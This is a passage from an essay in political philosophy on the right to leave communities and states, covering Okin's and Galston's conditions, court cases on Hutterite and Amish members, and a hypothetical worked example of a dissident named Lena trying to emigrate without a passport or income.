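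Okin also pointed out that such a woman may love her family and her faith. She wants fairer treatment at home, and anyone who tells her she can always leave is asking her to give up most of what she values.

The political theorist William Galston, who would give communities a good deal of freedom, lists four conditions for a meaningful right to leave them. People have to know that other ways of life exist, be able to judge them, be free from brainwashing, and be able to manage in one of them. Automation would make the fourth condition easier to meet in one respect, because people who left would not need skills that employers wanted. But they would need an income that their family or community could not cut off.

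Courts have sometimes protected communities more than the people who leave them. In 1970, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that former members of a Hutterite farming colony, who had joined another church, could not take a share of the property they had helped build. Two years later, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted.

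A guarantor that took Okin's objection seriously would have to do at least the following:

- Make sure that every child learns about other places from someone her community does not control, and gets enough schooling to live in one.
- Give documents and money to each adult personally, so that a husband or community leader cannot withhold them.
- Provide a safe place to stay for the first months, with advice in her own language.
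- Protect her right to return, so that trying another life is less of a gamble.

Most of these tasks would cost little, but the first would send outsiders into schools that a community regards as its own. Nozick thought that children should somehow learn about the alternatives, but recognised that their communities might object. Kukathas would rather accept that some children grow up knowing little of the outside world than give a state the power to correct this, because the state may use that power to impose its own beliefs. That danger is real, but a child who has never heard of another way of life has not chosen to stay, so inspectors with a very short list of things to check seem justified.

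New technology could make exit much harder to guarantee. Ramsahoye imagines governments that use AI to shape people's minds so that they never want to leave, and *Mapping Positive Visions* raises the same possibility for digital minds. An open border would not help such a mind, so the guarantor would have to regulate how people create minds.

### Leaving without income or a passport

Suppose Lena lives on the basic income of a state that taxes machines. She has no savings, and officials have refused her a passport because she criticised them.

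1. **Documents.** Present law entitles her to a passport, but nobody can make the officials issue one. Nozick's central authority or UniGov could order them to. A guarantor with narrow powers could give her a document of its own, as the League of Nations did for stateless refugees from 1922. More than 50 governments came to recognise these "Nansen passports", although they did not have to admit the people who held them.
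2. **The border.** If the guards have her name on a list, the guarantor's document won't get her past them. UniGov or Ramsahoye's federation could intervene. Without such a body, she depends on other states threatening her government together, and they are unlikely to do this for one unknown critic. The government might still let her go, since it saves 22,000 a year if she leaves.
3. **The flight.** An airline will not carry her without a visa unless the guarantor promises to cover any fine.
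4. **Admission.** Nozick leaves her outside, because no community has to take her. The open immigration that Kukathas's view requires would let her into another country, although no association there would have to accept her as a member. She could settle on one of Alexander's islands if there were any. Ramsahoye's federation would give her a right to enter, and a fund that paid the host country 4,000 a year would give the country a reason to want her.
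5. **Income.** The right to enter doesn't feed her. Of these arrangements, only the fund clearly provides the 20,000 she needs, unless she finds a community willing to support her.
6. **Pursuit.** Her old government accuses her of fraud and asks for her back. Her new country gains only 2,000 a year from her presence, and her old one can easily offer more than that. She needs a court that can refuse the request.

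If her new country also mistreats her, she has to move again. The fund's income and the guarantor's document would make the second move easier than the first, whereas under present law she would start again with nothing.
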